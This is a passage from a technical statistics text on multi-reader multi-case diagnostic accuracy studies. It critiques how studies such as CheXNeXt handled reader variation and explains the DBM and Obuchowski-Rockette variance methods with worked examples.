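Another shortcut is to pool all the readings and analyse them as if they came from a single reader. If the 1,000 readings from five readers and 200 cases are treated as independent, the standard error is calculated as though the study had 1,000 patients. This is worse than the case-only bootstrap because it omits most of the effect of Cov2 as well as the reader term. In the invented example, the standard error would be roughly √(Var/J) = 0.015, half the true value, and coverage would be about 69%. With 2,000 cases, coverage would be about 45%. A bootstrap that redraws patients and keeps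 all five readings of each patient together would recover the effect of Cov2 but not the reader term.

Pooling can also change the AUC itself. Suppose one reader gives every normal case a 1 and every diseased case a 2, and another gives every normal case a 4 and every diseased case a 5. Each reader separates the cases perfectly and has an AUC of 1. When their scores are pooled, the first reader's diseased cases rank below the second reader's normal ones, and the AUC falls to 0.75, even though the readers differ only in how they use the scale.

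According to Hansson, Månsson and Båth (2021), in *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by comparison with gold standard ROC software*, the older program ROCFIT was designed for a single reader, so users had to pool their observers. In an earlier comparison, pooling happened to offset a second error, the program's failure to account for the same patients appearing under both imaging conditions. An interval can therefore have a reasonable width only because two errors offset each other.

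Yes-or-no readings have the same problem. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) observes that when researchers pool sensitivity and specificity separately, they almost always calculate the confidence intervals from the number of cases rather than the number of readers.

### A simulation of fixed-reader analysis

The formula implies that a fixed-reader analysis will produce too many false positives if readers truly differ and the conclusion is meant to apply to readers in general. Hansson and colleagues included such an analysis in their simulations, but not under those conditions. They studied visual grading, in which observers rate the quality of images made in two ways. The outcome measure is an area similar to the AUC, and 0.5 means that neither kind of image gets higher ratings.

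For each setting, they simulated 100,000 studies, each with new observers and new cases, and made the two kinds of image equally good. A sound method should then give a significant difference in 5% of the studies. With readers fixed, the rate was the same for any number of observers, including one. It was close to 5% with many cases, but too high with few cases when the method was a bootstrap interval using the ordinary, count-based area. With readers random, the bootstrap gave significant results too rarely, especially when observers were few or highly variable.

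The simulated observers differed only in how erratic their ratings were. None of them truly preferred one kind of image, so every observer's true area was 0.5 and the reader variance was zero. The underestimation factor is then exactly 1, and a fixed-reader interval doesn't understate the uncertainty. The simulation is a fair check of the formula in this case, and it also shows that allowing for readers can reduce power when readers' true areas are the same. But its apparently good result for fixed readers doesn't show how they perform when the true areas differ.

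That would require the observers' true areas to scatter around 0.5, with some people favouring one kind of image and some the other. The invented example suggests how high the false-positive rate would then be. When a claim about readers in general is tested against the correct value, the rate is 100% minus the coverage, so for five readers it would be 8%, 29% and 70% at the three study sizes. Forster and Dickinson's psycholinguistic simulations did include real variation in the factor that the analysis ignored, and their worst rates were roughly similar.

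Hansson and colleagues suggest running both analyses when there are few observers and treating a large discrepancy as a sign that the group of observers is statistically unstable. This check is useful, but "unstable" may be the wrong word. Apart from estimation error, the ratio of the two standard errors is the underestimation factor, which can be large in a well-run study simply because the readers differ and there are many cases.

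## The CheXNeXt study and readers who answer only yes or no

The calculations so far assume that every reader has an AUC, which requires graded scores. In most clinical work, radiologists only decide whether a finding is present. A reader who answers only yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, which give a single point in the ROC diagram instead of a curve. To compare such readers with an algorithm's AUC, researchers have to estimate the rest of the curve. The developers of CheXNeXt, a chest X-ray algorithm from 2018, fitted one curve to all their readers at once.

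### One curve for nine radiologists

*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested CheXNeXt on 14 findings in 420 chest X-rays. Three specialist chest radiologists labelled every image, and the study treated their majority vote as the correct answer. Nine other radiologists, six of them board-certified and three senior residents, answered yes or no for each finding on each image. This took them four hours on average.

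For each finding, the researchers had nine pairs of sensitivity and specificity. They fitted an increasing, concave curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, to these points and took the area under it as the radiologists' AUC. They also assumed that the curve was symmetric in sensitivity and specificity, so a curve that includes a sensitivity of 0.50 with a specificity of 0.93 also includes a sensitivity of 0.93 with a specificity of 0.50.

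The radiologists' estimated AUC depends heavily on the assumed shape of the ROC curve. For lung masses, the six board-certified radiologists had a pooled sensitivity of 0.495 and a pooled specificity of 0.933. A concave curve through that point could have an AUC anywhere from 0.71 to 0.93. Nine points narrow the range, but if they all lie at the high-specificity end, the assumption of symmetry almost entirely determines the other end of the curve. Rajpurkar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing AUCs this way is "not a perfect comparison", and they report six other measures alongside the AUC.

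The researchers calculated the intervals with a case-only bootstrap of 10,000 rounds. In each round, they refitted the curve to the same nine radiologists' answers on the resampled images, then recomputed both AUCs and their difference. Each interval is the range left after removing an equal share of the results from each end.

With 14 findings, at least one difference could easily look significant by chance. The researchers therefore divided the usual 5% error rate by 14 (a Bonferroni correction), which gives a 99.6% interval for each difference. CheXNeXt was significantly better than the radiologists on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, with an AUC of 0.862 against their 0.808. The difference was 0.053 after rounding, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.101. CheXNeXt was significantly worse on cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), emphysema and hiatal hernia. The other ten differences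 were not significant.

### Would different radiologists have changed the results?

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer criticized this method in *Docs are ROCs*. They objected to the symmetry assumption because readers in clinical practice rarely follow a symmetric curve. They also objected to the bootstrap, and rightly, because it redraws only the cases and so underestimates the standard errors. Rajpurkar and colleagues discuss many limitations of their study, but not the number of readers. They refer once to "these practicing radiologists", but the conclusion in the abstract is about practicing radiologists in general.

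A rough calculation can show whether the omission matters for atelectasis. It is only illustrative, because it treats the radiologists' AUC as an average of nine individual AUCs.

1. The estimate is 0.050 above the lower limit. A 99.6% interval extends about 2.91 standard errors each way, so the case-only standard error is 0.050/2.91 = 0.0172.
2. For the interval to reach zero, the standard error would have to be 0.053/2.91 = 0.0182.
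3. The reader term would have to make up the difference in variance, which is 0.000331 − 0.000294 = 0.000037.
4. With nine readers the reader term is σ²_R/9. This gives σ²_R = 0.00033 and σ_R = 0.018.

Using half the interval's full width in step 1 gives 0.021 instead, so a reader standard deviation of roughly 0.02 would be enough. That is quite a plausible value. The estimate for the 29 radiologists in Jordan who read chest CT scans was about 0.018. The same calculation for all four significant findings gives:

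| Finding | Algorithm minus radiologists (99.6% interval) | σ_R that would bring zero into the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) | 0.018 |
| Cardiomegaly | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) | 0.028 |
| Emphysema | −0.208 (−0.508 to −0.003) | 0.036 |
| Hiatal hernia | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) | 0.11 |

The hernia result looks safe because the radiologists' AUC was 0.985, which leaves little room for true AUCs to vary by anything like 0.11. The emphysema result is also fragile because only about 18 of the 10,000 draws lie beyond each limit of a 99.6% interval, which makes the limits uncertain. On a bell-curve approximation, the simulation error in the upper limit of −0.003 is about 0.005, so a fresh set of 10,000 draws from the same readers and images could have put that limit above zero.

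The case-only interval for atelectasis was only slightly too short. With a σ_R of 0.02, it would have been 7% longer, running from about −0.001 to 0.107. Leaving out reader variation still matters here because the lower limit was so close to zero. For consolidation, the algorithm's lead was almost the same, at 0.052, but the lower limit was −0.001 and the study reported no difference.

The bootstrap compared the algorithm and the radiologists on the same redrawn images, which is good practice. Based on the published intervals, the two AUCs for atelectasis had a correlation of about 0.5 across the draws, which reduced the standard error of their difference from about 0.024 to 0.017. But using the same images reduces only the case term, so the reader term becomes larger by comparison.

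However, a fitted group curve is not an average of AUCs, so the true effect of sampling other radiologists could be larger or smaller than this estimate. Nine equally skilled radiologists with different cut-offs would have points elsewhere along the curve, which would change the fit even if σ_R were zero. Measuring the whole effect would require resampling both the radiologists and the images, and refitting the curve in every round.

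Adding a reader term would leave the ten non-significant differences non-significant, but it would weaken the conclusion that the algorithm matched the radiologists on those findings. The abstract reports "radiologist-level performance" on 11 findings, and the Stanford ML Group's project description calls the algorithm equivalent to the radiologists on ten. A non-significant difference doesn't show equivalence. On fibrosis, the algorithm trailed by 0.091, more than on cardiomegaly, but fibrosis counted as radiologist-level because its interval was wide (−0.198 to 0.016). Under this rule, a less precise study would tend to find equivalence more often. The interval for pleural effusion (−0.042 to 0.040) is better evidence that the algorithm and the radiologists performed similarly, though it also omits the reader term.

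### The intervals for pooled sensitivity

The other measures in the study may have a larger problem. To calculate the sensitivity of the board-certified group, Rajpurkar and colleagues combined the six radiologists' answers into one list of 2,520. For masses, the group's sensitivity was 0.495, with an interval from 0.443 to 0.546. The algorithm's was 0.754, with an interval about twice as wide, from 0.644 to 0.860.

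The algorithm's interval implies that about 61 of the images showed a mass, so the six radiologists would have made 366 readings of those images. If all 366 were independent, the interval for the group would run from 0.444 to 0.546, which almost exactly matches the published one. The same calculation gives a similar match for nodules, consolidation and effusion. This suggests that the bootstrap resampled individual readings instead of keeping the six readings of each image together, although the paper says only that the draws came from the validation set.

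But readings of the same image are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the correct interval would be about 1.6 times as wide, even before adding a term for variation between readers. The algorithm's advantage in sensitivity for masses is large enough to remain statistically significant with the wider interval, but its smaller advantages on other findings might not be.

### Averaging sensitivity and specificity

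The CheXNeXt team fitted a curve and so avoided a different problem, which affects the estimate itself rather than its margin of error. Many researchers average the readers' sensitivities and specificities separately and plot the result as the "average reader". *Docs are ROCs* cites a systematic review that found such naive averages in at least 70% of publications comparing AI with humans.

Suppose one radiologist has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60, while a more conservative colleague has 0.60 and 0.95. On a standard bell-curve model, both are on the same ROC curve and are equally good at telling diseased from normal cases. Their average sensitivity and average specificity are both 0.775, but a reader on the same curve with equal sensitivity and specificity would have 0.829 for both. Because the curve is concave, the average of two points on it lies below it. An algorithm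 with the same curve as the two radiologists would therefore appear to beat their average.

More data doesn't correct this bias. Even with a thousand such radiologists and a million cases, the interval would narrow around 0.775. A method that removes the bias can still have intervals that are too narrow, as in CheXNeXt.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer say that such averages consistently bias results in favour of AI. That is true if the aim is to compare ability, but the average also describes what happens to patients. If the two radiologists in the example each see half the patients, the department detects 77.5% of disease and correctly clears 77.5% of healthy people. An algorithm that achieved 82.9% on both would be an improvement because it would use one cut-off consistently, even though it is no better than either radiologist at distinguishing diseased from healthy patients. Average sensitivity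 and specificity are reasonable measures for that comparison, as long as researchers don't present the gap as a difference in skill.

### Summary ROC curves

The remedy in *Docs are ROCs* comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of results from many studies. Studies of a diagnostic test often report just one sensitivity and one specificity each, and their cut-offs differ. Statisticians combine these results by fitting a *summary ROC curve*, which describes the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity across all the studies. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose treating each reader as a study. The software needs only each reader's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

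The model they used assumes that a reader's curve has the form

sensitivity = (false-alarm rate)^θ

A smaller θ means a better reader, and the AUC is 1/(1 + θ). For example, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 give a θ of 0.139 and an AUC of 0.878. One point therefore determines a reader's entire curve. The random-effects version of the model lets θ differ between readers and estimates how much it varies. The model still assumes the shape of the curve, although the curve doesn't have to be symmetric.

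Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied the method to several well-known AI studies. For most of these studies, they read the doctors' results off the published graphs by eye, so the numbers are approximate.

| Study | Task | Algorithm's AUC (95% interval) | Doctors' summary AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteva and colleagues | Skin cancer | 0.94 (not given) | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| MRNet | Any abnormality on knee MRI | 0.937 (0.895 to 0.980) | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
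| CheXNet | Pneumonia on chest X-ray | 0.77 (not given) | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

The skin cancer study shows the bias from averaging. Esteva and colleagues plotted the average of 22 dermatologists, and it fell inside the algorithm's curve, which suggested that the typical dermatologist was worse than the algorithm. By the critics' reading, only four of the 22 were worse than that average point. On the summary curve, the dermatologists did better than the algorithm. For MRNet, the re-analysis found no significant difference, as the original study had.

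CheXNet, an earlier algorithm from the Stanford group, shows the variance problem. Its developers compared it with four radiologists by F1 score, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, and reported that the algorithm was significantly better. The radiologists' average point was close to the summary curve, so there was little bias to remove, but the summary interval is very wide. The test set had only about 60 cases of pneumonia, and four readers provide little information about radiologists in general. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer conclude that the evidence for a meaningful difference is not compelling. They could not run a formal test, and an AUC comparison can't directly overturn an F1 result, but the radiologists' interval easily includes the algorithm's AUC of 0.77.

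### Readers who share cases are not separate studies

Studies in a meta-analysis normally have different patients, so their errors are independent, but the readers in a fully crossed study all read images from the same patients. For this kind of study, *Docs are ROCs* is only partly right that the summary curve automatically takes both readers and cases into account.

The omission is easiest to see for a simple average of J readers' AUCs. An unusually hard set of cases lowers all the AUCs together, so it doesn't make the readers differ from one another. The expected variance among the observed AUCs is therefore σ²_R + Var − Cov2. A random-effects meta-analysis works out its standard error from this spread and so estimates the variance of the average as roughly (σ²_R + Var − Cov2)/J. The variance formula from the previous section can be rearranged as

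variance of the readers' average = (σ²_R + Var − Cov2)/J + Cov2

So the meta-analysis omits Cov2, while the case-only bootstrap omits σ²_R/J. Which method is worse depends on which of the two is larger. The invented values from the previous section (σ_R = 0.03, with Var = 0.0012 and Cov2 = 0.0006 at 200 cases) give these results:

| Readers | Cases | True standard error | Standard error if readers count as separate studies | Coverage, separate studies | Coverage, case-only |
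|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 74% | 92% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 91% | 71% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.026 | 0.0087 | 49% | 94% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.0069 | 81% | 87% |

With few cases, the remedy is worse than the method it is meant to replace. It becomes better at about 670 cases with five readers and at 1,200 with nine, which is nearly three times as many cases as CheXNeXt had. Adding readers makes the problem worse because the meta-analysis treats each one as a new study with new patients. The actual summary-curve model works with θ and weights the readers, so these figures won't apply to it exactly, but it has the same flaw.

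Oakden-Rayner concedes in a footnote to the blog version of *Docs are ROCs* that the estimated variation between cases is "artificially low" because the readers in most such studies all interpret the same images. Oakden-Rayner still defends the method as much better than current practice. That is fair for the bias from averaging, but whether it is fair for the standard error depends on the study.

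MRNet is probably an example of the problem. The doctors' summary interval is 0.032 wide and the algorithm's is 0.085, although both rest on the same patients. If one doctor's AUC is about as uncertain as the algorithm's, an interval as narrow as 0.032 would require a correlation below 0.14 between the doctors' errors, even with no reader variance and an unlimited number of doctors. The correlation was 0.43 in the study of aortic tears, and at that value the doctors' interval in MRNet would be at least 0.056 wide. The comparison is rough because the doctors' AUC comes from a fitted curve and the algorithm's from graded scores. For CheXNet, the objection strengthens the critics' conclusion, since the correct interval would probably be even wider.

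The remedy treats readers as separate studies, which is much closer to the truth when the readers see different patients. In the breast screening study by McKinney and colleagues, another of the critics' examples, each radiologist had read a different set of mammograms.

### Methods that count both readers and cases

Researchers can avoid the curve and analyse sensitivity and specificity directly, each with a standard error that accounts for variation among both readers and cases. This is simpler than analysing the AUC because sensitivity involves only diseased cases. With no diseased–normal pairs, the AUC's seven variance terms reduce to three: readers, cases, and the combination of reader and case. The same is true of specificity, which involves only normal cases.

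*Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*, a review by FDA statisticians Song, Xu and Xiong, describes a method that Gallas, Pennello and Myers published in 2007. The method needs neither resampling nor an assumed distribution. An invented example with three readers and four diseased cases shows how it works. A 1 means the reader correctly called the case diseased.

| Reader | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | Sensitivity |
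|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The average sensitivity is 0.50. To get its variance, count how often two readings are both correct, separately for each way in which they can be related:

- A reading paired with itself: 6 of 12, or 0.500.
- The same reader on two different cases: 8 of 36, or 0.222.
- Two different readers on the same case: 8 of 24, or 0.333.
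- Different readers on different cases: 14 of 72, or 0.194.

The last number is the baseline, because those readings have nothing in common. Having the same reader raises the rate by 0.028, which estimates the reader variance. Having the same case raises it by 0.139, which estimates the case variance. The part specific to one reader and one case is 0.500 − 0.222 − 0.333 + 0.194 = 0.139. Each is then divided by the number of readers, cases or readings:

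0.028/3 + 0.139/4 + 0.139/12 = 0.056

The standard error is the square root, 0.236. Without the reader term, it would be 0.215. Neither is a useful estimate with so little data, but the calculation is the same for nine readers and 420 images. The estimated reader variance can be negative by chance when readers are few or similar.

Song and colleagues review six methods. One is a bootstrap that redraws readers, diseased cases and normal cases. It fails if every reader gets every case right, because every redrawn sensitivity is then 100% and the standard error is zero. Several others adapt analysis-of-variance methods developed for the AUC by replacing each reader's AUC with their sensitivity or specificity. Chen and colleagues did this in 2014 for yes-or-no agreement data and also covered how to plan a study's size. These adaptations can produce intervals that extend below 0 or above 1.

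A regression model on the log-odds scale keeps estimates between 0 and 1, but its central value describes a typical reader on a typical case, which differs from the average over all readers and cases. If the log-odds of a correct answer average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the central value corresponds to a probability of 88%, while the average probability is about 82%. Song and colleagues warn that some investigators report the central value as if it were the average.

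*Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, illustrates the analysis-of-variance approach. Observers scored teeth from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as positive. They then compared sensitivity and specificity across three versions of each image, treating both readers and cases as random. The study also reports descriptive sensitivities with Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that assumes independent observations. Only the formal comparisons account for variation among both readers and cases, so anyone quoting an interval from the study has to check which analysis it comes from.

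A newer method for yes-or-no readings doesn't appear to treat readers as random. In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Analysis of Binary Diagnostic Tests*, Lee and Lee (2026) document a software package based on an article they published with Jang the same year. The package compares imaging techniques using conditional logistic regression, a method for matched data, and its tests are equivalent to the McNemar and Cochran tests. The documentation doesn't mention variance between readers. The source code of an earlier version, *R/MRMCbinary.R*, lets the user measure readers' effects against a chosen reference reader, which is how one normally handles fixed readers. The code also requires at least two imaging techniques and every combination of technique, reader and case. These requirements suit studies like the one on aortic tears that the package includes as its example, but not a comparison of nine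 radiologists with an algorithm that reads each image once.

An analysis can also make the opposite omission, generalizing to new readers but not to new patients. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimated how often an AI system's yes-or-no decisions about cell nuclei would agree with those of a future pathologist. The analysis generalizes from five pathologists to others like them, but it treats the images as fixed, and they came from only five patients. In one of two reading conditions, agreement was about 55%, but the model's estimates ranged from 50% to 65% when Olayinka left out one patient's slide at a time. With so few patients, ignoring the variation among them is as serious an omission as ignoring the variation among readers.

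Studies could avoid much of the difficulty by asking readers for a yes-or-no decision first and then for a score, as Gallas recommends. The decisions give sensitivity and specificity as they would be in practice, and the scores let researchers calculate an AUC for each reader. The instructions should make clear that the score is for ranking cases and is not a probability.

Oakden-Rayner objects in the blog version of *Docs are ROCs* that doctors rarely give confidence scores in practice, that the scores tend to cluster at the extremes, and that an artificial task can change how people perform. The objection has some merit, since 31 of the 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed used confidence scores for tasks where clinicians don't. But scores clustered at the extremes still contain at least as much information as a yes or no. If the nine CheXNeXt radiologists had given confidence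 scores, each would have had an AUC, and the standard error could have included the variation between them.

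## Analysis-of-variance methods for readers and cases

Once every reader has an AUC, two standard methods can give a standard error that allows for both readers and cases. Statisticians developed them in the 1990s for studies in which each reader interprets every case under two conditions, or *modalities*. The modalities may be two imaging techniques, such as the two kinds of MRI in the study of aortic tears, or the same images with and without help from AI. (Comparing readers with an algorithm that works alone takes an adapted version.)

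An ordinary mixed model, a regression with random effects for reader and case, needs an outcome for every combination of reader and case. Measures of reader performance don't provide one, according to a University of Iowa notice for a lecture by Stephen Hillis. A single case has no AUC, for example, because an AUC compares diseased cases with normal ones. Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz got around this by constructing a number for each case. Obuchowski and Rockette analyzed the AUCs themselves and included the variation between cases in the error term.

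### Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz: a number for every case

The Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) method of 1992 uses the *jackknife*, a relative of the bootstrap that leaves out one case at a time instead of redrawing cases at random. *Significance Testing using the DBM Method*, a chapter of Chakraborty's online textbook, gives the formula for the resulting *pseudovalue* of case k, where K is the total number of cases:

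pseudovalue = K × (AUC from all cases) − (K − 1) × (AUC without case k)

A case's pseudovalue is roughly its contribution to the reader's AUC, and it is low for cases that pull the AUC down. In the invented six-case table, reader A had an AUC of 0.833. Without D3, the diseased case that A scored low, the AUC would be 1, so the pseudovalue of D3 is 6 × 0.833 − 5 × 1 = 0. Without D1, the AUC would be 0.75, so the pseudovalue of D1 is 1.25. The others are 1.25 for D2, 0.42 for N1, 0.83 for N2 and 1.25 for N3.

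The six pseudovalues average 0.833, which is A's AUC. The two are always equal when the AUC is calculated by counting pairs. With other accuracy measures, the average can differ from the original estimate and even exceed 1, so later versions of the method shift the pseudovalues until their average equals the estimate. Hillis and Berbaum describe this improvement.

Each reader now has a number for every case in each modality. DBM treats these numbers as ordinary measurements and fits the model

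Y_ijk = μ + τ_i + R_j + C_k + (τR)_ij + (τC)_ik + (RC)_jk + (τRC)_ijk + ε_ijk

Here Y_ijk is the pseudovalue for modality i, reader j and case k, μ is the overall average, and τ_i is the effect of modality i, which the study is designed to measure. The remaining terms are random, each with a mean of zero and its own variance. A term in brackets is an interaction, meaning a single effect specific to the combination of factors in the brackets, not their product.

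| Term | Meaning when the modalities are "with AI" and "without AI" | Affects the difference between modalities? |
|---|---|---|
| R_j | Reader j is better or worse than average under both conditions | No |
| C_k | Case k is easy or hard for everyone under both conditions | No |
| (τR)_ij | Reader j gains more or less from the AI than other readers do | Yes |
| (τC)_ik | The AI helps or misleads readers in general on case k | Yes |
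| (RC)_jk | Reader j finds case k unusually easy or hard under both conditions | No |
| (τRC)_ijk and ε_ijk | The AI has an unusual effect on this reader for this case, or the reader was inconsistent | Yes |

Nobody can separate the two effects in the last row unless readers repeat the whole study, so in practice they share one variance, σ²_ε. The terms without a τ cancel when one modality's average is subtracted from the other's. With J readers, that leaves

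variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²_τR/J + σ²_τC/K + σ²_ε/(JK)]

In a two-modality study σ²_τR/J takes the place of σ²_R/J as the reader term, the one that a case-only bootstrap omits.

### Obuchowski-Rockette: correlated errors

The Obuchowski-Rockette (OR) method of 1995 models the AUCs directly:

AUC_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + e_ij

This model adds two terms for the modality to the earlier model for a single imaging technique. It has no case terms, so the effect of random variation in which cases were included goes into the correlated errors e_ij, which are described by four numbers. The values for the aortic study come from the variance and correlations that Hillis and Schartz report.

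| Quantity | What it measures | Aortic study |
|---|---|---|
| Var | Variance of one reader's AUC in one modality, from the sampling of cases and the reader's own inconsistency | 0.00080 |
| Cov1 | Covariance between the same reader's errors in the two modalities | 0.00035 |
| Cov2 | Covariance between two readers' errors in the same modality | 0.00034 |
| Cov3 | Covariance between two readers' errors in different modalities | 0.00024 |

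Researchers get these estimates from fixed-reader methods such as DeLong's and average them over all pairs of the same type. For readers A and B in the six-case table, the jackknife formula in *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists* gives a correlation of 0.58 between their errors, close to the 0.56 from all 729 bootstrap draws.

Cov2 should be at least as large as Cov3, because two readers' results share at least as much chance error when they look at the same kind of image as when they look at different kinds. For the same reason, Cov1 should be at least as large as Cov3, and Cov3 should not be negative. According to the *MRMCaov for R User Guide* (Smith and Hillis, 2025), Obuchowski and Rockette also expected Cov1 to be at least as large as Cov2, but Hillis later showed that the method doesn't require this.

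The test statistic, in the form that Hillis gave it, is

F = MS(T) / [MS(TR) + J × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

MS(T) and MS(TR) are mean squares from the analysis of variance. With two modalities, MS(T) is J/2 times the squared difference between the two average AUCs. MS(TR) is half the variance of the readers' individual differences, so it is small if the difference is about the same for every reader. If the modalities are equally accurate, the numerator and denominator of F have the same expected value, and F should be around 1.

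The squared standard error of the difference is 2/J times the denominator, which works out as

(variance of the readers' differences)/J + 2 × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)

A paired t-test on the readers' AUCs would use only the first part. The second part accounts for chance effects that all the readers share. If the study happens to include many cases in which the AI is unusually helpful, every reader's gain will be too large, and the spread between readers will not reflect this error. *Docs are ROCs* proposed treating readers as separate studies in a meta-analysis, which also fails to account for these shared effects.

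### Agreement between the methods, and the degrees of freedom

In 2005, Hillis, Obuchowski and colleagues showed in *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* that the two methods give identical results when they use the same accuracy measure, the same method of estimating covariances (the jackknife, in DBM's case) and the same degrees of freedom. The methods look very different, but their models correspond term by term. For example, Cov2 − Cov3 in the OR model equals σ²_τC/K in the DBM model.

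OR has a firmer theoretical basis than DBM. DBM treats pseudovalues as independent observations although they are all computed from the same data, and *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* (2008) lists the lack of a satisfactory theoretical model among the original method's drawbacks. OR can also use other covariance estimates and extends to more study designs. Some researchers now combine the two methods. For example, the dental study *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* computed DBM pseudovalues by omitting each of 56 cases in turn, then analysed them within the OR framework.

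The third condition, the degrees of freedom, caused the most trouble. The denominator of F is an estimate based partly on only a few readers. If five readers happen to show similar gains, MS(TR) will be too small and F too large. The normal distribution's multiplier of 1.96 applies when the standard error is known, so random-reader methods use larger multipliers from the t distribution. Using the F distribution in the test corrects for the same uncertainty (with two modalities, F is t squared). The *degrees of freedom* measure how much information the estimate contains, and the fewer there are, the larger the multiplier.

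For two modalities, Obuchowski and Rockette originally used J − 1 denominator degrees of freedom, as if the whole denominator came from the readers. The resulting test was far too cautious. In *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, another chapter of the textbook, Chakraborty recalls simulating 2,000 studies with no true difference. The test should have found a significant difference in about 100 of them, but it found none. The same caution inflated sample sizes. Robert Wagner told Chakraborty that the published tables required so many readers and cases that a practical study seemed doubtful.

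DBM's original degrees of freedom had a different fault. In *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods* (2007), Hillis found that they could come close to zero, which made some confidence intervals extremely wide. Hillis proposed a replacement that works for both methods. For two modalities it is

df = (J − 1) × [(MS(TR) + J × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)) / MS(TR)]²

The formula allows for error in MS(TR) but treats the covariances as known, which is reasonable because they are estimated from many cases. If MS(TR) makes up half of the denominator, a chance error in it has half the relative effect on the total, which is equivalent to having four times as many degrees of freedom. The covariance term can't be negative, so the degrees of freedom never fall below J − 1.

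### From mean squares to an interval

In the aortic study, five radiologists averaged an AUC of 0.941 with one kind of MRI (spin-echo) and 0.897 with the other (cine). *Significance Testing using the DBM Method* gives the mean squares of the pseudovalues, and dividing them by the 114 cases puts them on the AUC scale. The calculation is then:

1. The difference is 0.0438, so MS(T) = 5/2 × 0.0438² = 0.004796.
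2. The five readers' differences have a standard deviation of 0.0332, so MS(TR) = 0.0332²/2 = 0.000551.
3. Cov2 − Cov3 is 0.000105, and five times that is 0.000525.
4. The denominator is 0.000551 + 0.000525 = 0.001076, and F = 0.004796/0.001076 = 4.46.
5. The degrees of freedom are 4 × (0.001076/0.000551)² = 15.3.
6. The standard error is √(2/5 × 0.001076) = 0.0207.
7. With 15.3 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.13, so the interval is 0.0438 ± 0.0442, or −0.0004 to 0.088. The p-value is 0.052.

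The result just misses significance, and the same mean squares show how much depends on the choice of analysis.

| Analysis | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases random, Hillis's degrees of freedom | 0.0207 | 2.13 | −0.0004 to 0.088 | 0.052 |
| The same, with the original OR degrees of freedom | 0.0207 | 2.78 | −0.014 to 0.101 | 0.10 |
| The same, with the normal multiplier | 0.0207 | 1.96 | 0.003 to 0.084 | 0.035 |
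| Readers fixed | 0.0187 | 1.98 | 0.007 to 0.081 | 0.021 |
| Cases fixed | 0.0148 | 2.78 | 0.003 to 0.085 | 0.042 |

The difference is significant if the conclusion is limited to these five readers or to these 114 cases, but not quite significant if it extends to readers and patients in general. The reader term makes up only about a fifth of the variance, but that is enough to move the lower limit below zero. Whether a p-value falls just above or just below 0.05 matters little, though. All five intervals favour spin-echo by a few hundredths, with a good deal of uncertainty.

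This calculation uses an estimate of 0.0002 for σ²_τR. If that estimate is right, the true gains from spin-echo for the middle 95% of radiologists range from almost nothing to about 0.08. Hillis considers this at least a moderate difference between readers.

### False positives in simulated studies

Statisticians need data from modalities they know are equally accurate to check how often a method finds a difference that isn't there. They usually simulate these data with a model that Roe and Metz published in 1997. Each score is built from a fixed amount for diseased cases, random effects for the reader and the case, their interactions with each other and with the modality, and random noise. All the random parts follow normal distributions. The original 12 settings combine three levels of accuracy (median AUCs of 0.70, 0.86 and 0.96) with large or small shared case effects and large or small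 differences between readers.

In these settings, individual readers truly perform better with one modality or the other, but these differences average to zero across the population of readers. The settings are therefore a proper test of the situation that Hansson and colleagues left out of their simulations.

In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* (2023), Hillis used the four settings with a median AUC of 0.86 and added a version of each in which the two modalities are identical in every respect. The identical versions imitate comparisons such as one between scans at two slightly different radiation doses. The results below are for the OR method with Hillis's corrections and DeLong covariances. Each rate is an average over 8,000 simulated studies.

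| Readers | Normal + diseased cases | False positives, equal average AUC | False positives, identical modalities | Negative variance if Cov2 − Cov3 is left unconstrained, identical modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 + 25 | 6.1% | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 50 + 50 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 25 + 25 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 50 + 50 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 25 + 25 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 1.1% |
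| 10 | 50 + 50 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3% |

The target false-positive rate is 5%, and simulation error is about half a percentage point either way. With five or ten readers, the method's rate is on target or slightly below it. With three readers and modalities that differ, the rate is somewhat too high, but the excess is small compared with the 29% rate that the invented example implied for five fixed readers and 2,000 cases.

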